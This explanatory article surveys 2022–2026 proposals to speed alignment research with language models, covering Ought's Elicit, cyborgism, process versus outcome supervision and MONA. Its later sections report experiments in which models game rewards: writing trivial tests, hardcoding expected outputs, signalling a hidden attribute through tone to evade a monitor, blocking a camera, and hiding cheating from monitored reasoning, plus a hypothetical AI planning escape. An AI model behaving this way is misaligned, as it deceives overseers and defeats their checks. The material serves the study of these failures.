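# Cyborgism, Ought and other proposals to speed up alignment research by assisting humans with language models

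## Why some researchers wanted AI to assist alignment research and not take it over

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2022 and 2023 several small groups proposed using language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make alignment researchers more productive. They wanted a human researcher to stay at the centre of the work, while other plans of the time would have handed it to AI systems. Ought, a non-profit lab, built a research assistant called Elicit. A team from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, started "accelerating alignment", a project to build tools for summarising, drafting and brainstorming. Others developed Loom, an interface for exploring many possible continuations of one text, and then cyborgism, a programme for pairing a human closely with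 a model.

### The models

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece, roughly a word long, that could come next. To write, it picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A base model has learned only to do this, from a very large body of existing text. If given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the base model that most people in this debate had in mind.

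A tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further, for example on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions or acts as an assistant. The standard example from this period is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and that people preferred the result to a base model a hundred times larger. But some customers found its answers much less creative, and the cyborgism group later gave a similar complaint as its reason for staying with base models.

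An autonomous agent is an AI system that selects actions towards a goal with little human help. GPT-3 was poorly suited to this role. It could process only a few pages of text at a time, and its earlier output, including any mistakes, influenced what it wrote next, so long pieces of work tended to drift.

### A small field and little time

The field that hoped to use these models was small. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022) estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers and another 100 people in governance, policy and similar work. The technical figure is uncertain, with a range of 99 to 558, and most earlier estimates were 200 or lower. By this count, OpenAI and DeepMind had about 20 people each, and nearly half of the groups listed had fewer than ten. The Alignment Research Center, a well-known theory group, had two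 people by the same count and three according to *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview also from 2022.

Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, employed far more people than alignment research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, put the ratio at roughly 300 to 1. That implies about 90,000 capabilities researchers, which is plausible only if most machine learning researchers are included. The 2022 count favored a narrower definition, covering only people who push the state of the art forward. It suggested that this group was far smaller, but almost certainly still larger than the number of people working on safety.

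Recruitment would not close the gap quickly, since the field would reach about 1,000 technical researchers around 2030 if the trend held. Newcomers also had trouble understanding the state of the research. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, attributed this to researchers sharing ideas quickly and across many media.

Some researchers feared there was too little time to wait for the field to grow. *Cyborgism*, the 2023 text that set out the programme of that name, starts from the expectation that humanity will eventually lose control of its future to one or more powerful autonomous agents unless people coordinate to prevent it. The programme's stated goal is to get as much useful intellectual work as possible out of language models before that happens. A researcher who believes this has good reason to want better tools this year, as well as a larger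 field in eight years.

The same belief implies that the tool is risky, because it could have dual use and speed up capabilities research too. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years of capabilities work away, and alignment researchers finish one unit of work a year. If the tool doubles the speed of both fields, the dangerous system arrives in year five, and alignment researchers have finished ten units by then, the same number as without the tool. In general, if the tool multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and that of capabilities research by *c*, the alignment work done before the system arrives changes by a factor of *a*/*c*. Differential acceleration means making *a* larger than *c*, since the tool does harm if *c* is larger and less alignment work is finished in time.

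It was far from clear that AI could help alignment research more than it helped capabilities research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 essay by Jan Leike, who co-wrote that plan. Leike conceded that a system built to do alignment research might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress more, and noted that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research looks much like time spent on ordinary machine learning. Ought thought the answer varied from task to task. In the spring of 2022, its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each good example of a task that AI might do for alignment researchers, and asked for tasks that would help alignment more than capabilities. Turning a rough proposal into experiment code does not meet that criterion, but checking whether a piece of philosophical reasoning about human values is correct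 might.

People were still debating this in late 2026. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues that the two fields share the same bottlenecks, since AI systems that are bad at messy conceptual reasoning are bad at it in both. A commenter replied that better training data for philosophy would barely improve a model's AI engineering skill, and that companies were already working so hard to improve that skill that outsiders would add little.

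### Two ways to use the models

OpenAI planned to train AI models until it could hand over to them almost all of the intellectual labour of alignment research, while human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the results. It based this plan on the argument that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce.

The strength of that argument depends on the kind of research. In the later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical work from conceptual work. Empirical work resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Conceptual work can often be tested only by people thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak test. The distinction matters because much of the field's work was conceptual. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticized many alignment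 researchers for doing theory with little connection to actual models. Someone reviewing machine-written theory would often have had only their own judgement to rely on when assessing a persuasive argument.

Another approach is to leave the research with humans and make them faster or better at it. *Cyborgism* proposes that researchers reorganize how they work around what language models do well, and it objects to training agents to replace humans in parts of the research process. One of its reasons is that a model able to replace a researcher needs steady goals and coherence over long stretches of work. Models lack these traits, and a dangerous autonomous agent would need them too, so anyone who supplies them is doing capabilities research.

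In practice the two approaches shade into each other. The researcher Ian McKenzie, who asked a number of colleagues about automating alignment research in 2022, found that people meant three overlapping things by the phrase. He put them in order of decreasing human involvement:

- **Level 1:** AIs help humans work faster, for instance through brainstorming, autocomplete, and automatic summaries or explanations.
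- **Level 2:** AIs produce original contributions, such as an insight into the nature of intelligence, a problem that researchers had overlooked, or an entire alignment proposal.
- **Level 3:** AIs build aligned successors. Humans entrust an aligned system with building the next one, and it has to do all the alignment research that this requires.

McKenzie judged that the field was firmly at Level 1. Models were good at completing code and could produce ideas similar to those in their prompt, but they were not great at summarising or explaining anything complex. He thought Loom and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, could save researchers some time but were unlikely to be decisive.

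Some of the people who wanted AI to assist researchers also wanted it to go beyond Level 1. Ought said that it preferred tasks like inventing new approaches to Eliciting Latent Knowledge (the open problem of getting a model to report what it knows) over tasks like summarising papers, and a model that invented a good approach would be at Level 2. The difference between assisting researchers and replacing them therefore depends more on who decides what to do with the model's contribution than on how clever that contribution is.

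### Whether useful help would come before danger

Level 2 raises the question of whether a model could do original alignment research before it becomes dangerous. McKenzie wrote up the views of five researchers, who disagree.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to become dangerous before it could solve alignment. In his view, solving alignment means understanding how to control minds, and a system that understands this better than humans do could use that knowledge for many dangerous ends, much as teaching a machine to drive blue cars also teaches it to drive red ones. Directing such a system at the small target of a complete, working solution would already require a solution to alignment.

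John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thought that models could help with autocomplete or literature search but not with the hard parts of alignment research. If someone asks a text predictor for an alignment essay from 2040, it might predict, perhaps accurately, that a misaligned AI is faking the essays by then. Wentworth also used bits to measure how hard a system would have to search, with each bit doubling the chance of success. Going from a 50% chance of solving the problem to certainty takes one bit, while going from one in a million takes about twenty, and searching that hard is far more dangerous.

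Evan Hubinger was more hopeful about models that only generate text. He thought GPT-3 had shown that a system can be intelligent without being a coherent agent, and that a powerful model of this kind should be able to produce alignment research safely. The hard part is making sure that training has produced such a model, and not one that behaves like it during training while pursuing some other goal.

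Ethan Perez thought the field should try using language models to help with alignment research. Nobody knew whether models would be able to do useful work before they tended to deceive, and the models of 2022 could discuss deception competently without being deceptive themselves. Perez wanted researchers to build many tools at once, so that they could plug in stronger models when those became available, and to be somewhat careful with any tool that would also help capabilities research.

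Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, saw AI help with alignment as the default path and hardly a plan. He was unsure how dangerous the first AIs with superhuman skill at alignment research would be, but leaned towards thinking they would be significantly less power-seeking than humans. He thought the best preparation was to continue ordinary alignment research, since later systems could learn from its findings.

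None of the five objected to Level 1. Soares granted that Codex was already speeding up experiments but doubted that this would solve the problem in time. Views differed widely on using AI for original thought. McKenzie understood Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, to be quite confident that useful intelligence arrives only after misalignment, while most others were less sure. Yudkowsky, whom Ought quotes, compared the request for a weak, safe system that does world-saving work to "asking for nonwet water". Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, took nearly the opposite view in the same document, saying that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research oneself. OpenAI listed as a limitation of its own plan that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous.

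Nobody in this exchange gave a number for the speed-up they expected, which McKenzie later regretted. Ought did at least offer a way to think about it. If 70% of alignment research is easy to automate and AI can't help with the other 30%, that 30% remains a bottleneck. Even if the easy part took no time, the research as a whole would go only about 3.3 times faster (1 divided by 0.3). That would be a large gain for a field of 300 people, but it would not be enough if the remaining 30% needed decades.

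Experience with later models has settled part of the argument. The commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* found Anthropic's Opus 5.5 much more helpful for empirical alignment work than the earlier Opus 4.1, and thought current models were aligned well enough that ordinary improvements would keep making them more helpful. This supports Perez and Ngo, but it is weaker evidence against Soares, who had placed the difficulty elsewhere. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) also does so, arguing that AI was rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research but in March 2026 could not yet replace human judgement about which questions matter and whether a precise version of a question still captures the original worry. *Differential acceleration* itself adds that competence may not be what is lacking. Humans have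 to trust an AI before they hand conceptual research to it, and the post predicts that trust will be harder to obtain than skill.

The groups that chose to assist researchers gave different reasons for thinking this approach was safer. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that if humans understand and check each step of a system's reasoning, they don't need to train it on final results, so it has no final score to game. *Cyborgism* argues that a base model has no goals of its own, so only the human directs it. The AI Safety Camp team announced its project in *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* in March 2022, and promised to tailor its tools to alignment researchers and not to publish the details of its methods, so that capabilities researchers would benefit little from them.

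## Ought's proposal to supervise the steps of reasoning instead of the results

Ought claims that a system trained on its steps has no final score to game. This claim rests on a distinction that Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who led the lab, drew in April 2022. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine learning systems on a spectrum. Developers of outcome-based systems, at one end, judge only the final result and adjust all the parts together to improve it, a method known as end-to-end training. Process-based systems, at the other end, consist of steps that a person can understand, and people supervise each step directly.

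A search engine could sit anywhere on this spectrum. In the outcome-based version, a neural network learns to match documents to queries, and developers adjust the whole network until users rate the results highly, without anyone needing to know why a document ranks first. In the process-based version, developers first write down how an ideal judge would assess a result. Whether a page is trustworthy, for example, depends on smaller questions, such as whether its author is an expert in the field. The developers train a separate network to answer each question and then combine the answers. A compromise would keep the separate questions but use people's ratings to decide how much each answer counts.

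A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, contains three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game will unfold. But DeepMind trained all three together to win, so this network only has to be useful to the other two and may represent nothing that a person would recognise. Ought contrasts MuZero with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

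### Breaking a question into smaller ones

To build a process-based system, someone has to turn a long task into short ones that each make sense independently. This is factored cognition. Ought gave an example in a public question session in August 2022. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The question "Was this a double-blind study?" breaks down like this:

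- Were the participants blinded?
  - Did the trial use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs have to do with placebos?
      - Does this one paragraph say that there was a placebo?
  - Could participants tell which group they were in?
- Were the researchers blinded?

At the lowest level, a model is given one paragraph and answers one question about it. It might also return a confidence level and point to the phrases that support its answer. A person can check this quickly, and can also write many correct answers for the model to learn from. The system uses these answers to answer the higher-level questions, and eventually the original one. A designer can decide in advance how to split up the original question, or the system can do it, since splitting up a question is also a small task that people can demonstrate and check. Elicit, the research assistant Ought built on this idea, was meant to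 answer questions of this kind about published studies.

The method works only if correct small answers add up to a correct large one. Suppose the placebo in a trial tasted different from the drug, so that every participant could guess their group. A system could answer every question about each paragraph correctly and still be wrong about whether the trial was blinded, unless somebody had thought to ask about taste. One commenter on Ought's essay worried that people don't have the right processes laid out for models to follow. Ought had run into a related problem in its early experiments on factored cognition. The results seemed brittle and depended heavily on the task, and when an experiment failed, the lab often could not tell whether the method or the choice of task was to blame.

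### Why Ought preferred to supervise steps

Ought's first argument concerns tasks whose results nobody can measure in time. A company that wants to keep people watching videos finds out within minutes whether a change worked, and it can train AI on an enormous number of such results. People who forecast the effects of a vaccine over thirty years, or who work on AI policy or alignment research, have no such data. If AI learns only from measurable results, it will become good at persuading people and designing toxic molecules before it becomes good at thinking that might help people manage it. Ought hoped to correct this imbalance by splitting long tasks into short ones that people can give feedback on.

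Ought's other argument is that supervising the steps is safer. Developers can't specify an objective such as avoiding all side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so they score systems on how good the results seem. As systems become more capable, tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution will become an easier way for some of them to raise the score than doing the job. To avoid this, Ought would choose each component because people understand what it does, and would never adjust it to raise an overall score.

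The safety argument is incomplete because people still have to judge the components. Ought would train the components on human demonstrations and feedback, so a component could learn to give answers that only look right to the person rating them. That person is harder to fool, though, when judging a claim about one paragraph than when judging a thirty-year plan. Ought also granted that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, since training sets its weights to whatever makes the network as a whole work.

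Stuhlmüller and Byun were far from sure that process-based systems would win. They thought that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any single measure. For example, if the owner of a process-based search engine lets training adjust all its small networks to please users, the results will improve. But the network that used to judge expertise will now produce whatever number helps the ranking, and nobody will be able to interpret it on its own. Computer vision and language processing had already moved to end-to-end training, and the more structured systems in those fields had fallen far behind. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps.

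The essay suggests that an advanced process-based system might remain process-based if it reviewed every proposed change to itself and rejected those that would blur the role of a component, even if they improved the results. A commenter asked why the people running such a system would include this rule when they had so much to gain by leaving it out. The commenter thought cost was a more hopeful reason for such systems to last, since a company building a robot arm might find it cheaper to combine a general vision network with a general movement network than to train a single network for that one arm. Another commenter doubted that process-based systems are easier to predict, because someone who knows what a system was optimized for may foresee its failures better than someone who has to read thousands of lines of human-written code.

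Ought expected that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would want an alternative for the most important uses, and it wanted process-based methods to exist by then. It did not need process-based systems to outcompete others in every use.

### Three ideas under one name

Other researchers soon used the term "process supervision" for different proposals. Ought proposed building a system out of small components whose jobs people understand. Teams at DeepMind and OpenAI kept one large model and gave feedback on each step of its written reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also kept one large model, but would allow most of its reasoning to be hidden. He required that training reward the model only for how good each proposed action looks in advance, never for the real-world results of its actions. Since 2025 this version has also been called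 MONA.

A developer could adopt any one of these without the others, so a good result for one is only weak evidence for the rest. Feedback on reasoning steps has the most supporting evidence, nearly all of it from mathematics.

### Rewarding each step in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a language model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where the written reasoning contains at least one mistake.

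One version of the model learned to imitate full human solutions, which counts as process supervision. Another learned from its own attempts, keeping those that reached the right number. Their final-answer error rates were nearly the same, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But the imitating version made a mistake in the reasoning behind 11.4% of its correct answers, compared with 19.8% for the version trained on answers. When asked how many face masks someone uses in two days, the answer-trained version reached the correct number, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for reasoning mistakes are rough, since the people rating the steps often disagreed.

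The team also trained reward models, which score answers and can pick the best of many attempts. They trained one kind only on whether final answers were correct and another on almost 10,000 human judgements of steps. The first kind matched the human judgements of steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can compute the answer internally. Using the first kind to train the language model, instead of checking the answer directly, reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The best version trained on step judgements reached 3.8%.

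In arithmetic, then, outcome supervision can approximate process supervision without anyone labelling steps. The DeepMind team warned against expecting this in other domains. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in arithmetic, but an assistant rated on user satisfaction may score higher by manipulating users. The team's rule of thumb was to supervise outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and to supervise the process where it doesn't.

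OpenAI ran a similar comparison with harder problems and far more feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a demanding benchmark, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team trained a reward model on the labels and used it to choose among many solutions to the same problem. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 82%, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to about 25%.

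The solutions chosen this way were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The team also tested the method on recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, which had come out too late to be in the model's training data. On these exams, the reward model trained on steps scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

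This comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. So the team ran a smaller comparison on identical data, using its large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers. Supervising steps still worked better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think the DeepMind team saw little difference in final answers because that team had few step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' own data, a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

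Safer methods often make a system perform worse, and researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the result as a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, which could make developers more willing to adopt the method.

This was encouraging for Ought, but it tested little of what Ought had proposed. OpenAI used the step labels only to train the model that scores solutions, and did not use that model to train the one that writes them. Both models were large networks, not collections of small, understood parts. The labellers could also see the correct final answers, which the team used to find convincing wrong solutions for them to label. Alignment research has no such answer key, which was the reason Ought gave for supervising the process.

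### Removing the reward for real-world consequences

Karnofsky's version addresses the danger that training will reward misbehaviour that nobody notices. Suppose an AI system that earns money for a company bends a rule slightly and earns more as a result. Training strengthens the tendency, and over time the system bends rules more boldly and hides it better. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns in brain-like ways, set out Karnofsky's remedy in July 2023, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*:

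1. The system thinks for a limited time without internet access or contact with people, and then proposes an action, such as sending a certain email.
2. In a small fraction of cases, people pause the system and judge how sensible the proposal looks before anyone carries it out.
3. Training uses this judgement to adjust only what the system did since its previous proposal.
4. The system continues with its task, but nothing that happens because of the email ever affects its training.

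The thinking in the first step could last five hours and be impossible for people to follow. Ought wanted to avoid this kind of hidden reasoning, so the two proposals protect against different things.

In *MONA* (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave the idea a mathematical form and tested it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. If the steps of a task earn rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the system learns to choose its first action to maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, often with less weight on later rewards. Under MONA, it learns to maximise *r*₁ + *A*₁ instead, where *A*₁ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

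Rewarding each step does not achieve this by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward every step and still credit the first step with the second step's reward. A model can then gain by using its first step to make cheating easier in the second, which the paper calls multi-step reward hacking. To isolate this effect, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards and varied only how far ahead rewards counted toward a step during training.

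In their first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivially easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The set-up was partly artificial, in that the team instructed the model to be a bad programmer because it would otherwise have had little left to learn.

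The second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model reached a nearly perfect score without alerting the monitor, which should have been impossible. It had learned to signal nationality through tone: it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with the same finances. When the team swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and swapping made no difference.

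An accident during the research suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The team once reversed the penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but the model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment used a simple grid world in which a program was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw this happen. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one block and then collect a reward for both blocks. With MONA, it pushed in only one block, as intended. When the team made the overseer's predictions less accurate, the program had to look further ahead to perform well, but there was still a range of planning distances at which it performed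 well without cheating.

MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on observed results. In one variation on the loan task, the team based its approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. The overseer has to base approval on a prediction instead, but can put great effort into making it, for example by commissioning research or running a prediction market.

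Cheating within a single step remains possible. In a summary of the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the model sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected output for every test. They argue that if developers keep the steps small, such cheating is easier to detect and usually does less harm. They wanted MONA ready for systems whose plans people can no longer understand, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

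### What happens between the visible steps

Byrnes objects that calling any of this "process-based" is almost a shell game. An AI asked to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars thinks, prints a proposed step, carries it out, then thinks again and prints another. The printed steps look like a process, but each one is the outcome of the hidden thinking before it. While thinking, the AI might plan an escape, and the next printed step might be the first move in that plan. People can hope that the printed steps are the only process that matters, but Byrnes sees no particular reason to expect this.

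After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes accepted that Karnofsky's version solves the narrow problem it was meant to solve. It would still teach a system to make its proposals look better than they are, but this is much less dangerous than teaching it to seize power. Byrnes still worried that the system would acquire long-term goals anyway. Thinking about the future helps it predict which proposals people will like, so training may strengthen concerns about the future that go beyond the next proposal. Such a system could pass every check until a new situation let it act on those concerns. Karnofsky thought this was less likely than trouble from rewarding bad outcomes directly.

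Byrnes's stronger objection was that this training would make systems less capable. It rewards a system for making its next proposal look good, not for advancing the project. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane suggests asking the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be the best question to ask next, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from a thousand similar questions that wouldn't help, and could learn to do so only by repeating much of the work. Also, if the system reports being unsure about the rules for laser safety and proposes buying the official standard for $225, the supervisor can't tell whether it already has the information in the standard.

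The system would also miss good ideas that people don't understand. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. He thought these drawbacks together might keep an AI trained this way from achieving anything significant.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never find such a move, and consider this a reasonable sacrifice when people can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, answered a similar worry about usefulness in the discussion below their summary. In his example, an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but at the next step the overseer sees the mistake and approves going back. The system would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. That seems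 right for booking a table, but it doesn't address the aeroplane case, where the overseer lacks the knowledge to see that anything has gone wrong.

Byrnes assumed that future AI will learn mostly by reinforcement, in a brain-like way, and said that his conclusions might not apply to language models. His criticism also covered only Karnofsky's version. He understood Ought's version to rely on restricting the amount of hidden computation, an approach he did not evaluate in detail.

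Ought had already faced the same objection in its August 2022 question session, when someone asked why the small components would not themselves be misaligned. It replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and that their internals are easier to study. Narrow, well-specified tasks also make it easier to collect feedback and to search deliberately for failures. Ought called end-to-end training "ML's magic juice" and did not expect to avoid it altogether, but thought that any reduction would help.

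Byrnes partly agrees with this reply. If each step contained only a little hidden computation, he would stop worrying about a planned betrayal, but he would also doubt that the system could get much done. The disagreement is therefore about whether many small steps that people understand can add up to difficult intellectual work. A question about blinding in a medical trial can easily be divided into questions about paragraphs. Ought's first argument depends on also being able to divide the work of developing a new idea in alignment theory into small steps, which may not be possible.

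### How outcome-based training came to dominate

The strongest systems came to be trained partly on results, as Ought had feared. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and other companies followed with their own reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A central part of their training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests, and earns reward if the final answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method for its R1 model in January 2025. It had also tried scoring individual steps but gave up, partly because steps are hard to define and judge, and partly because the model can learn to exploit the scoring system.

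This reverses part of Ought's safety argument. Ought expected systems to game the measure of outcomes. But an exact check of a mathematical answer is hard to game, while a model trained to score steps has weaknesses that another model can find. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such scorers bring back the problem that checkable answers had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can raise them without reasoning any better. Outcome rewards can still be gamed where the check is incomplete, as with the programs that listed the expected test results.

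Step labels were also criticised for their cost. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human labelling as reliable but expensive and hard to scale, and presents a method meant to avoid it. A model reasons about someone else's solution, predicts whether its outcome is correct, and is rewarded only if the prediction is right. Finding a faulty step improves the prediction, so the model learns to check steps as a by-product. This builds on a 2022 finding by Uesato and colleagues, whose reward model began to track the quality of the reasoning although it was trained on answers.

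More recently, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* has moved closer to Ought's original idea by giving every part a defined job. A computer checks each step against a specification of what that kind of step must take in and produce, with no human labels or learned scorer. But the check covers only what the specification can express, and nobody has a specification for a sound argument about human values. MONA rules out feedback based on how things eventually turned out, but the same paper notes that researchers often have to use such outcomes to estimate the value of an action when AI agents act over many steps.

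Ought was right about the pressure to supervise outcomes, but it was wrong if it hoped that process-based methods would by now be competitive at the tasks where AI has advanced fastest. Computers can check the answers to most of those tasks, and the DeepMind team had recommended outcome supervision for such tasks in 2022. The success of reasoning models in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence against Ought's claim about long-term forecasting, policy and conceptual alignment research, where computers still can't check the answers.

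Reasoning models write out their steps in words, and in late 2026 researchers still read them for signs of deception or cheating. Ought wanted people to correct the steps during training, but many safety researchers now advise against rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model could read the reasoning of a model in training and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. This is more direct evidence against penalising reasoning than the loan experiment, where the model hid nationality even without a penalty. Overseers are more likely to learn something from the reasoning if they leave it alone, but only to the extent that it reflects the computation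 inside the network, and Uesato and colleagues had cautioned that it need not.

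## Elicit, the research assistant Ought built on this idea

Ought wanted to show that small, checkable steps could add up to useful intellectual work, so it built Elicit, a product that worked this way. By April 2022, researchers could type a question into the Elicit website and get a table of relevant papers, with a one-sentence answer drawn from each. Ought hoped other developers would copy the method because it worked well, even if they had no interest in safety.

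### Why Ought began with literature reviews

In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a podcast interview, Byun and Stuhlmüller recalled that Ought at first avoided literature reviews because they expected many other teams to build tools for them. The earliest version of Elicit helped people turn vague beliefs about world events into probabilities. But forecasters mostly lacked good research, not a way to express probabilities, so Ought switched to a general research assistant. Ought asked people who signed up what they most needed help with, and around 30% said literature review, by far the largest group.

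The task also suited process supervision. Researchers in medicine and other fields write systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question by following an explicit, repeatable procedure. The founders described teams of about five people who work for more than a year and might narrow 10,000 papers to between 50 and a few hundred, then extract the key details from each. Experts had already split this work into steps, so Ought could copy the steps and compare its results with theirs. It concentrated on questions like "What are the effects of X on Y?", because most studies of this kind report the same few things: who took part, what treatment they received and what the researchers measured.

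*Elicit*, Ought's April 2022 post setting out its plans, gives another reason, more closely related to alignment. If a tool could help novices reproduce experts' judgements, Ought might learn how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### How the 2022 version worked

The literature review combined about ten subtasks. Ought published a description of them as they stood in April 2022. If someone asked how creatine affects cognition, the main steps were:

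1. Elicit removed words like "the" and "and" from the question and used the remaining keywords to fetch the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers from Semantic Scholar, a free academic database.
2. A small version of GPT-3 ranked these papers by relevance, a second model refined the ranking, and Elicit kept the top eight.
3. For each of the eight, a large version of GPT-3 wrote one sentence on what the abstract implied about the question.
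4. Other models filled in further columns, such as the number of participants, the dose, and whether the study was a randomised controlled trial (one that assigns participants to treatments by chance).
5. If the user opened a paper, two more models looked through later papers that cited it, to find those most likely to criticise its methods.

Some subtasks need the results of others. For example, Elicit can't summarise the top eight papers until it has ranked them, but it can then summarise all eight at once. Ought's engineers recorded these dependencies as a graph, and a program ran every subtask as soon as its inputs were ready. This saved time, because the largest models took more than a second per query.

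In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller compared Elicit with Google Scholar and with GPT-3 on its own. Google Scholar returned sentence fragments, and researchers had to work out whether a paper addressed their question. GPT-3 gave a coherent answer, but researchers had no way to judge whether it was true. Elicit showed the source of each answer and let users mark good papers to get more like them. Byun and Stuhlmüller wanted researchers to remain "in the architect's seat" even when they had many AI assistants.

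Elicit could not yet assess the quality of studies, the part of a review that takes the most judgement. It summarised bad studies in the same way as good ones, and offered only rough clues to quality, such as the journal and the number of citations. Ought advised users to think of Elicit's output as 80–90% accurate.

Invented claims were a persistent problem. When Ought gave GPT-3 an abstract and a few examples of the task, the model often produced statements that the abstract did not support. Ought called this "capable but unaligned" because the model had the whole abstract and could have copied the most relevant sentence. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of one task) made the claims more relevant but at first made the inventions worse. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning with better examples reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable.

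In early 2023 the team tried another method. It wrote criteria for a good summary, such as containing only information from the abstract, and trained a model using another model's judgements of how well its summaries met them. This was close to Ought's proposal because the team judged the summarising step by criteria specific to that step, not by whether users liked the final table.

### Improving a system one step at a time

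A system made of steps also needs a way to improve them. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought did this for Elicit:

1. Split the task into a few subtasks that a language model can do.
2. Run the system on test cases with known correct answers.
3. Score the results.
4. For each wrong answer, look at the intermediate steps to find the one that failed.
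5. Fix that step, for example by splitting it further, giving the model more context or rewriting its instructions.

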